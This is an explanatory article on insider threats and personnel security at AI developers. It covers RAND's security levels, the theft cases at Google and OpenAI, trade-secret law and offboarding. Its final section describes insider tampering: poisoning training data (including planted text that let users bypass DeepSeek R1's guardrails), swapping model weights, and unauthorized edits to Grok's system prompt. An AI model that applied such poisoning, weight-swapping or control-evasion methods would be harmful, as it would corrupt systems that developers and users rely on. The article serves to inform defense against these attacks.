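# Insider threats and personnel security at AI developers

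## What is an insider threat, and what does an AI developer have to protect?

An insider threat is the danger that harm will reach an organization through someone it has given access, such as an employee, a contractor or a partner's engineer, or through a stranger using one of their accounts. Personnel security is what organizations do to reduce that danger, from background checks on applicants to collecting laptops on the last day of work. Both ideas are decades old, but the problem is awkward for companies that train the most capable AI models because what they have to protect is easy to carry away. A trained model is a set of files, and someone may be able to explain the method for training a better one in a short conversation.

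### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a common starting point in the United States. It defines an insider as any person who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them, including employees, vendors and repair staff. The definition also covers former staff, such as a researcher who resigned last month but still remembers her work. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to harm the organization through that access or knowledge, whether the act is malicious, complacent or unintentional. CISA revised its insider threat guide for companies on September 9, 2026, adding material on remote work, AI and dismissals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

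In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, who once headed the British government's center for protective security, and his co-author Mercer define an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. CISA's definition covers everyone with a badge, few of whom are a threat, while calling someone an insider in the narrower sense accuses them of betraying trust. The broad definition suits an AI company better, because most of its controls have to apply to people it has no reason to suspect. Some publications, including *I'm Sorry Dave* and Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, now also call AI models insiders, but the subject here is people.

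### Malicious, careless, deceived, impersonated

Martin and Mercer sort human insiders by several characteristics, two of which are the most useful for telling cases apart. The first is intentionality, or whether the person knows that the act is illicit and potentially harmful. The second is external influence, or whether the person acts on their own account or an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces them.

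A malicious insider acts deliberately, perhaps for money, revenge or a cause, and may work alone or with an outsider (CISA calls the second case a collusive threat). Some join a company already planning to steal from it, but Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became malicious after they were hired. This may not be true of all insiders, since, as they also point out, the most skilled may never be found.

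Careless insiders intend no harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, from accidents, such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites an earlier RAND finding that more than 11 percent of reported US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the breached organization itself.

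When an insider is deceived or coerced, someone outside the company takes the initiative. A deceived employee might give a password to someone posing as the help desk, or explain a training method to a friendly stranger at a conference who is trying to obtain it. Intelligence officers call the second technique elicitation. A coerced employee knows that something is wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an adversary can create the pressure to cooperate. The adversary persuades someone to take a small improper step that seems not to matter, then reveals that it was a serious and possibly illegal breach and threatens to expose them unless they keep cooperating.

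In the last case, a thief uses an employee's stolen credentials without the employee's involvement, and the company's systems register a legitimate user. CISA's list of types has no separate category for this, but it should, because the employee may be entirely loyal and vetting would not have helped.

These kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management software company SailPoint, says that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very difficult to tell whether an action was malicious or a mistake. He has a product to sell, but the difficulty is real. A large download at midnight looks much the same in a log whether it was made by a spy, an outsider with a stolen password or an engineer working to a deadline.

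### What there is to steal or spoil

An AI developer's exposed assets fall roughly into six groups.

- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model.
- Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how behind a model: its architecture, the way its makers trained it, the tricks that make it cheaper to run.
- Source code holds many of those insights in working form.
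- Training data is partly public, since developers scrape much of it from the web or buy it from commercial suppliers. The methods for cleaning and selecting it are often the more closely held secret.
- Business plans include prices, strategy and products not yet announced.
- The behavior of deployed systems is something an insider can alter without taking anything away.

The last item differs from the others because it concerns integrity (preventing unauthorized changes) rather than confidentiality (preventing unauthorized access to information). An engineer who quietly edits a model's instructions breaches integrity, perhaps without breaching confidentiality. RAND's two frameworks for AI developers grade defenses against theft and leakage, so a high grade on either does not guarantee protection against sabotage, though some of the same controls would help.

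An insider can steal both weights and insights, but protecting them requires different defenses. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives two reasons for concentrating on weights. First, they are the product of everything that went into training, including computing that public estimates say cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the file avoids those expenses and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. Second, weights are comparatively easy to guard. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is conspicuous, and most people who use a model at work need only an interface for sending questions and receiving answers, not access to the weights themselves. A developer can therefore keep the files in a few places, and from the second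 of RAND's five security levels upward, they may be stored only on servers, not on laptops.

None of this applies to insights. The 2024 study acknowledged that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out of the building in their head, and that many more people need to know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues develop this point. A single training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so it can leak through a copied repository, a stolen file or a chat over dinner. Even a very valuable idea can be simple enough to leak this way. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism, the central part of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, could escape through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

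Whether stolen weights or a stolen insight does more damage depends on the thief. Stolen weights give the thief immediate use of one model, while an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a hypothetical adversary who obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models follow instructions well, before its inventors published it. The adversary would have gained no model to run, but would have had an advantage over successive generations of models. That advantage could be considerable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A small group without much hardware, however, would probably prefer the weights.

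### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 framework matches defenses to attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, searched for real-world precedents, and identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways someone might reach the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. They then divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), based on people, money, time and existing access. The bottom class is one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. The top class is a state's highest-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

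Each security level from SL1 to SL5 describes a system that can likely thwart the attacker class with the same number. The definition of SL5 is more tentative, requiring only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by attackers in the fifth class.

The third class of attacker is the first to name insiders, alongside criminal syndicates and industrial spies. A disgruntled researcher lacks a syndicate's budget and hacking skill but has access. RAND judged that robust defense against either takes comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. By RAND's assessment, a company at SL2 therefore has no adequate defense against its own staff.

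SL3, however, addresses only part of the insider problem, because the third class covers employees acting with their own resources. An employee recruited by an intelligence service is part of a fourth- or fifth-class operation, and several of RAND's vectors (bribes, extortion, seduction, the placing of a trained candidate in a job) describe such operations. Martin and Mercer regard insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power as the most dangerous. Careless employees can help attackers of any class. Experts in RAND's later study rated exposed credentials and misconfigured systems as exploitable by even the weakest attackers, because these weaknesses are the defender's own mistakes.

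That later study, which RAND published in July 2026, extends the framework to algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the 38 vectors and add six, for a total of 44. Two of the six concern people directly: former employees, who leave with knowledge in their heads, and elicitation. Three involve watching or listening, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, which can capture a few lines of code but not terabytes of data. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

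The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, address the same five attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and assumes that the weight-protection measures for the same-numbered level are in place. The table lists the attacker for each level and the main personnel measures that level adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds for personnel |
|---|---|---|
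| ISL1 | One amateur; days; up to $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights |
| ISL2 | One professional; weeks; up to $10,000 | Security training, a formal exit procedure, protected channels for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals, months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Background screening for relevant roles, software that flags unusual behavior, random spot checks |
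| ISL4 | 100 specialists with state resources; a year; up to $10 million | Surveillance that combines door logs, travel and communications; travel approval; disclosure of risky relationships; compulsory vacations and job rotation; review of publications; searches on exit |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with state resources; years; up to $1 billion | Security clearance or an equivalent, no remote work on insights, tighter travel limits, possibly housing on site |

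The biggest change is between the third and fourth rows. Up to ISL3, a company mostly watches what employees do with its systems and papers, as security-conscious defense contractors already do. From ISL4, it also looks at their personal contacts and travel. At ISL5, the benchmark restricts the most sensitive insights to people within a single country's clearance regime, which would shut out many foreign-born researchers.

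Compartmentalization, the division of knowledge so that no one person holds all of it, becomes stricter along with these measures. At ISL2, staff share information only with those who need it, and at the strictest level they work in only one compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the main structural defense against a planted employee. They reason that such a person is hard to detect, so the company should limit what the person can learn.

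The levels summarize the judgment of experts, including 20 who took part in the workshop for the 2026 report. Three of the 20 specialized in attacks through people and one in AI research. The participants largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 and on the importance of personnel security, but they split over whether the more burdensome measures were worth the lost productivity. RAND does not offer the levels as a certification standard or tell companies which level to choose. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. The levels are most useful for exposing gaps, such as when a company expects a foreign intelligence service to take an interest in it but has never screened a new hire.

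### Before trust, during trust, and underneath both

Martin and Mercer's three-part model is a simpler way to arrange RAND's long lists. Pre-trust measures are checks made before an organization decides to trust a person, covering identity, criminal record, education and work history, and sometimes debts or associates. In-trust measures apply once the person has access, and include continuous monitoring, confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, and what British practitioners call aftercare. Foundations, such as governance and culture, support both.

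If most known insiders turned after joining, pre-trust measures examined them when there was little to find. A company that spends heavily on vetting and lightly on everything afterward is protected mainly against the rarer case of an applicant who already intends to do harm. The model fits departure less well. Former employees keep their knowledge after they lose access, and for algorithmic insights that knowledge may be all an attacker wants. RAND's formal exit procedures belong to the end of the in-trust phase, and after that a company has little left besides legal agreements and goodwill.

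Martin and Mercer acknowledge that personnel security is an immature discipline and that only limited evidence supports many of its customary practices. Their model categorizes measures, and they make no claim about how well any of them works.

Each kind of insider endangers a different mix of assets, depending on what the person knows, what their account can access and who is directing them.

| Kind of insider | Assets most at risk |
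|---|---|
| Malicious | All six groups, within the person's reach; the clearest danger of deliberate changes to deployed systems |
| Careless | Insights and business plans, through talk and misdirected documents; code and data, through exposed passwords or misconfigured storage; weights, if a stray copy exists |
| Deceived or coerced | Insights, through elicitation; anything the person can open, copy or alter for the outsider |
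| Impersonated through a stolen account | Code, documents and data the account can open; weights and deployed systems if its permissions extend that far; what the owner remembers stays out of reach unless colleagues answer the impostor's questions |

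## What have employees taken from AI companies, and how did the companies and courts respond?

Since 2024, federal prosecutors in California have brought criminal cases against engineers at Google, OpenAI and other technology companies. The three cases described here involve chip designs, internal documents and recorded conversation, and prosecutors have not accused anyone in them of taking a model's weights. Only the case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has gone to trial, so its facts are the best established.

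### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips in those data centers and the programs that coordinate them. On May 21, 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading such documents to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied text from an internal document into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the note into a PDF and uploaded the PDF. Prosecutors said this conversion let him evade Google's existing data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material leaving the network, when they announced the first charges in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

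About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent that winter in China and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own startup, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That November he circulated a document there that cited experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

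Google first caught Ding for a smaller violation. On December 2, 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. On December 8, he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything. Google did not revoke his network access. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he made that download after signing the statement.

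On about December 29, Google learned that Ding had publicly pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November as its chief executive. Google then suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his office on December 4, 6 and 8, when Ding was in China. This was risky, because Google had an automatic alert for employees whose badge and login appeared in different places. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

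Press accounts disagree about how much the former Google engineer took, partly because prosecutors kept raising their count. The fullest total is in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, a report on a June 2026 hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) counts only the documents that prosecutors called trade secrets.

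| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | The confidential uploads, as prosecutors counted them in March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same uploads, as they counted them in February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | The government's later total for the uploads |
| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors called trade secrets at trial |
| More than 2,000 pages | Pages containing trade secrets, probably those of the 105 documents |

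Two widely repeated figures are page counts misreported as file counts: 14,000 files in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* and 2,000 documents in The Hacker News (2026). The uploads continue until May 2, 2023 in the indictment, but only until April in the Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence, which concerns the trade secrets. Both can be true if the last uploads contained confidential material that prosecutors did not charge as a trade secret.

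FBI agents questioned Ding in a car for about three hours without telling him of his right to silence, after officers had broken down his door and pointed guns at him. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded Ding's statements in the *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025), but allowed the contents of his devices because Ding had given up the passwords voluntarily. The prosecution could proceed without the statements because it had the files and Google's logs.

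In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Chhabria refused him a new trial in June, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), but threw out the seven espionage convictions in August. On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts.

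According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low. He also ordered two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The defense had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Anthony Levandowski, who took trade secrets from Google's self-driving car program as he left, received 18 months and a restitution order of about $756,000, according to the US Department of Justice.

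Ding is appealing. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer and US permanent resident who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding a recorder in a conference room that the company used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. The case involves no bulk download. No court has decided whether the accusation is true.

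Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, in Hebrew, gives the most detailed account of the criminal complaint. Between August 17 and September 16, 2026, Alfozan allegedly used an AI productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, including where outside partners usually met staff and which meetings were scheduled in a particular room that day. He was not authorized to attend the meetings held in the room where OpenAI later found the recorder. In September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his partner to ask how to build a recording device and access it remotely, and prosecutors attribute those questions to him. The prompts asked for speech-triggered recording and an encrypted memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026).

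OpenAI's security staff found the thumb-sized recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. They put a camera in its place. On October 5 the camera allegedly filmed Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag left in another room and found a similar recorder, along with his wallet and identity card. OpenAI fired him and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on October 9. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12.

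Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offense, using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In arguing that he should stay in jail, they also claimed that a member of the Saudi royal family, with whom he was in frequent contact, was trying to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). The Saudi consulate's offer to pay his entire bond troubled Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who wondered what Alfozan himself would lose by fleeing. Tse denied bail in October.

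In a later filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI during September, and that he had transcribed recordings with AI and uploaded some to Dropbox. They said many of the recordings contained "what may be trade secrets", according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Chhabria, the judge from Ding's trial, doubted that Alfozan should remain in custody if the government lacked the evidence for a more serious charge. Alfozan left jail on bond in November, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

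He is not charged with stealing trade secrets or spying for Saudi Arabia, and the complaint does not identify whom, if anyone, he meant the recordings for. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says the accusations do not fit his character. His lawyers also offer ordinary explanations for some of the suspicious details, saying that his wife left because her right to stay in the United States was about to expire, and that electronic devices found at his home monitor heating, water use and the cat's litter box.

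A job offer from abroad is weak evidence of espionage by itself, since foreign companies and governments recruit AI engineers openly. If prosecutors can prove he made the recordings, those would be much stronger evidence that he took something, but prosecutors would still need to show whom he took it for.

### Three engineers and the photographed screens

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers in San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The secrets at issue concern mobile processors, including their security and cryptography. They have no direct connection with AI models, but the alleged methods would work just as well at an AI developer.

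Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside communications platform, each named after one of the three defendants, and her sister allegedly did the same with other files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, copies then ended up on personal devices and on work devices at two other technology companies. Google's security systems detected Samaneh's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She signed a statement saying she had not shared anything outside Google.

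Prosecutors say the couple then changed method, photographing hundreds of screens over several months. The screens showed material from Google and from Khosravi's employer, which prosecutors call Company 2. The couple also allegedly kept opening Google secrets already stored on their devices. The night before a trip to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen. The photographs were opened on one of her devices while the couple were in Iran.

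The charges are conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. Prosecutors have not charged economic espionage, despite the Iranian connection, and all three defendants are presumed innocent. If the account is accurate, Google stopped the transfers from its own network but had no way to recover the copies. Company 2 was still vulnerable in its own offices because file-transfer logs don't record photographs taken of a screen.

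### What prosecutors and companies must prove

US law treats theft of trade secrets and economic espionage as separate crimes. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. To prove economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, an organization it controls or one of its agents. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15.

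An espionage conviction does not require a government's involvement. Before the trial, Ding argued that he could not be convicted of espionage because no government had sponsored the theft, but Chhabria rejected the argument, Courthouse News reported. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* overstates the requirement by summarizing the later acquittal as a failure to prove that he was working for China.

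Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind when he uploaded the trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent program in late 2023, and prosecutors also had evidence from that autumn that he wanted to work with state-controlled entities. By late 2023, in words MLex quotes from the order, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors pointed to his download in December 2023, when that intent was easier to show, but they had not argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft, so it could not support the espionage counts.

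A company does not need to wait for prosecutors. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court, where it needs to show only that its account is more likely than not. It must prove the following:

1. It owns information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and could not easily discover it by proper means.
2. It took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
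3. The defendant acquired the information by improper means, or disclosed or used it without permission, and knew or had reason to know that it came from a theft or a breach of confidence.
4. The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which is rarely in doubt for an AI developer.

Proper means of learning a trade secret include independent invention and taking apart a lawfully bought product, so a rival that works out the same training method by itself has done nothing wrong. If the owner wins, a court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and award damages for the owner's losses and the defendant's gains. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount.

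A company's security affects its chances in court because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The criminal law uses the same definition, and Ding's lawyers built much of their defense on this requirement. They argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labeled confidential material inconsistently. The prosecutors pointed to Google's guards, badges, logging, staff training and confidentiality agreements, and said that only employees with related duties could access the secrets in the charges. The jury sided with the prosecutors, and the theft convictions stand. Still, a company is in a bad position when it has to explain why so many people could open a document it calls a secret.

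### Why companies in California sue

In many American states, an employer can ask a researcher to sign a non-compete agreement, which is a promise not to join a rival for a period after leaving. California, where Google and OpenAI are based, makes almost all such agreements void for employees, and a law that took effect in 2024 extends the rule to agreements signed in other states. A researcher can therefore leave a San Francisco laboratory and join its competitor without a waiting period.

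Companies also cannot easily use trade secret law to keep a former employee from joining another company. Courts in some states accept the theory of "inevitable disclosure", which holds that a person who knows enough secrets is bound to use them in a similar job, but California's courts reject it. The federal act also forbids judges to bar someone from a new job altogether. Any conditions they place on the job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely on what the person knows.

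Without non-compete agreements, a Californian developer is left with confidentiality agreements and trade-secret suits, which both depend on proof that particular information was taken or misused. That proof is easiest to find when someone has copied files and hardest to find for algorithmic insights that a researcher remembers. A non-compete agreement would at least delay the use of those insights. Without one, the developer has more reason to keep good logs and limit who learns what.

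Elon Musk's company xAI has sued both a departing engineer and the company he planned to join. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that he had copied confidential files the month before, around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI says he admitted taking files when it confronted him. In early September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI confirmed that he no longer had its material. The alleged copying gave xAI grounds for a restriction it could not have obtained by contract.

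Later that September, xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI was hiring away xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by former employees without alleging facts showing that OpenAI had induced the thefts or used what they took. Hiring several people from a competitor is lawful, and if one of them arrives with stolen files, that does not prove that the new employer asked for them. Apple has also sued OpenAI, which has responded with its own allegations.

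### How long detection took

In these cases, the time between the first known act and its discovery ranges from days to more than a year and a half. The figures for the undecided cases come from the accusers' accounts.

| Case | First known act | Discovery | Gap | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, main uploads | May 21, 2022 | About December 29, 2023 | Just over 19 months | News of his investor pitch, then a search of old logs |
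| Ding, later upload | December 2, 2023 | By December 8, 2023 | Six days at most | Google's detection of the upload |
| Samaneh Ghandali | Unknown | By August 2023 | Unknown | Google's security systems |
| Li | July 2025 | By mid-August 2025 | A few weeks | xAI's own investigation |
| Alfozan | September 2026, or earlier | September 30, 2026 | About a month, if recording began in September | Security staff found the recorder |

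The longest and shortest known delays in detection both involve the same Google employee. The indictment does not explain why Google detected the December 2023 upload faster. Google may have improved its tools by then, or the upload may have attracted more attention because it came from China, where Google limited network access for traveling staff. Google found the earlier uploads when it searched his history, so it had held evidence of them for 19 months but had no reason to look.

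Averaging these figures would not give a reliable estimate of how quickly AI companies catch insiders. There are too few cases, and they include only people who were caught or accused, so the typical delay could be much longer.

The danger also continued after discovery. Ding kept his access for three weeks after Google first questioned him and used that time to move the stolen documents onto his own computer. The Ghandali indictment describes months of photography after Google had revoked Samaneh's access. Companies should measure both how soon they raise an alert and how long the person can still reach their secrets afterward, including copies already outside the company.

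### How to handle a departure

Many of these problems become acute when someone leaves. Offboarding is the procedure for ending a person's access and recovering company property. Good offboarding begins when an employee gives notice or, in a dismissal, before the company tells the employee.

The first step is to review what the person has copied, uploaded, printed or sent to personal accounts. Ding's main uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a search of the 90 days before his resignation would have caught his December upload but missed them. For someone who worked with closely held designs, a year is a better minimum, and any suspicious transfer should lead to a search of the whole available history. Google knew of such a transfer on December 8. A full search that day would probably have exposed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner, before Ding resigned and perhaps before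 he copied the files to his computer.

The company should next close the person's accounts, end open sessions, cancel keys that let programs log in without a password, deactivate the person's badge, and remove the person from shared channels and outside suppliers' systems. Cutting off all access as soon as someone resigns is safest for the files, but it treats every departing employee as a suspect and makes an orderly handover difficult. A reasonable compromise is to remove access to weights, sensitive code and research documents immediately, keep email and handover notes available until the last day, and suspend all access if the review finds unexplained copying.

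The company then collects its laptops, phones and storage devices. It should lock them remotely if there is any delay in collecting them, and keep an exact copy of their contents before reissuing them. Google locked Ding's laptop on about December 29 and retrieved it and his work phone from his home on January 4. Personal devices are harder to deal with because an employer has no general right to search them. It can ask the person to return or delete company files and to sign a statement that they have done so.

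Such a statement may help in court, but it is poor evidence that the files are gone. Ding signed one while keeping more than 1,000 files, and prosecutors say the Ghandali defendants also submitted false ones. Asking a suspect to delete the files also risks destroying evidence. If the company already suspects theft, it should ask the person to let an independent examiner copy the device and then remove the company's files.

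An exit interview covers the confidential information a departing employee will remember. The interviewer should give concrete examples, such as an unpublished training method or the results of a failed experiment, because "all proprietary information" is too vague to guide anyone at a new job. The interviewer should also ask where the employee is going and whether any company files remain in a private account, though the employee may decline to name the new employer. The interviewer cannot forbid the move in California, and reminders about confidentiality should not discourage anyone in the United States from reporting suspected crimes to the authorities.

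A new employer can be liable under the federal act if it acquires or uses a secret that it had reason to know was stolen, so it should tell recruits in writing, before they start, to bring no files from their old job. It should also avoid assigning a recruit to rebuild the exact system they worked on at a competitor. If old files do appear, staff should stop reading, isolate the device and call a lawyer, since deleting the files quietly could look like a cover-up. These precautions matter even to a company that never wanted a rival's secrets. According to the Ghandali indictment, Google's files allegedly ended up on work devices at two other companies, and prosecutors have charged neither company.

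## How can someone inside tamper with a model, its data or its instructions?

Unlike theft, tampering changes the developer's own systems. An insider who does it can waste months of work or release a model that misbehaves for everyone who relies on it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

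### Four places to make a change

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and then on a smaller set of examples and ratings that teach it how to respond (post-training). Training code runs both stages and produces the weights. When developers deploy the model, they add a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Access to the training data, training code, weights and system prompt differs between companies, but a typical arrangement looks like this.

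| What changes | Who can normally change it | When the change takes effect | How the company might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data engineers and researchers; labeling contractors, for some post-training data; anyone who publishes online, for web text | After the next training run, often weeks or months later | Records of where the data came from, filters, tests of the finished model |
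| Training code | Researchers and engineers on the project | During the current run or at the start of the next | Code review, failed or slow runs, results that colleagues cannot reproduce |
| Weights | A small group that runs training and deployment | As soon as the altered file goes into service | A file that doesn't match the approved version, worse test scores |
| System prompt | Product engineers and others who can release updates | Almost immediately | Complaints from users, a log of edits |

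Crude damage to the weights is fairly easy to spot. Developers save snapshots throughout training and record how well each one performs, so a sudden drop in performance stands out. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone replacing the whole file with a version trained elsewhere. A company can detect this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If any part of the file changes, so does the fingerprint. The company can regularly compare the fingerprints of the model it is serving and the model it approved, and it can require more than one person to approve a release. Fingerprints help less during training because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed version for comparison.

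Outsiders can reach some training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Outsiders cannot control whether planted text gets past the developer's filters, but an insider may know how those filters work and may also have access to post-training data, which is mostly private. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because they expect attacks from the internet and underestimate the risk from their own staff.

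Their remedies include storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every change to a dataset, and known bad samples that the company plants to check that its filters still catch them. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters between teams. They concede that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate power in the few people who still understood the whole system, which is itself an insider risk.

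### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 and later accused him of sabotaging model training. According to a staff notice reported by Marketing-Interactive, Tian wrote and modified code to attack his team's training jobs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources.

By October, people on Chinese social media were claiming that he had tampered with thousands of graphics processors and caused more than $10 million in damage. ByteDance denied that the damage was that large and said he had worked in advertising technology and had no experience with its AI Lab, eWeek reported. In November the company sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. The lawsuit concerned a research project. ByteDance said its official projects and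 other business were unaffected, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

ByteDance's claims are allegations, and the company had reasons both to punish an intern publicly and to play down the damage. If its dates are right, it dismissed him one to three months after the first interference. Sabotage of this kind can take time to recognize because training runs also fail for innocent reasons, and a colleague's bug looks much like deliberate interference.

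Vetting for ability would not have helped either. Tian was first author of a paper that won an award that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and his ByteDance department had published the paper with Peking University, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*.

### Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began replying to dozens of posts on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, reported a day later that, according to xAI, someone had edited Grok's system prompt early on May 14 to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that the edit had bypassed its review process and that it had reversed the change. It did not disclose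 who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

xAI had given a similar explanation three months before. In February, Grok's prompt had briefly told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineering lead blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

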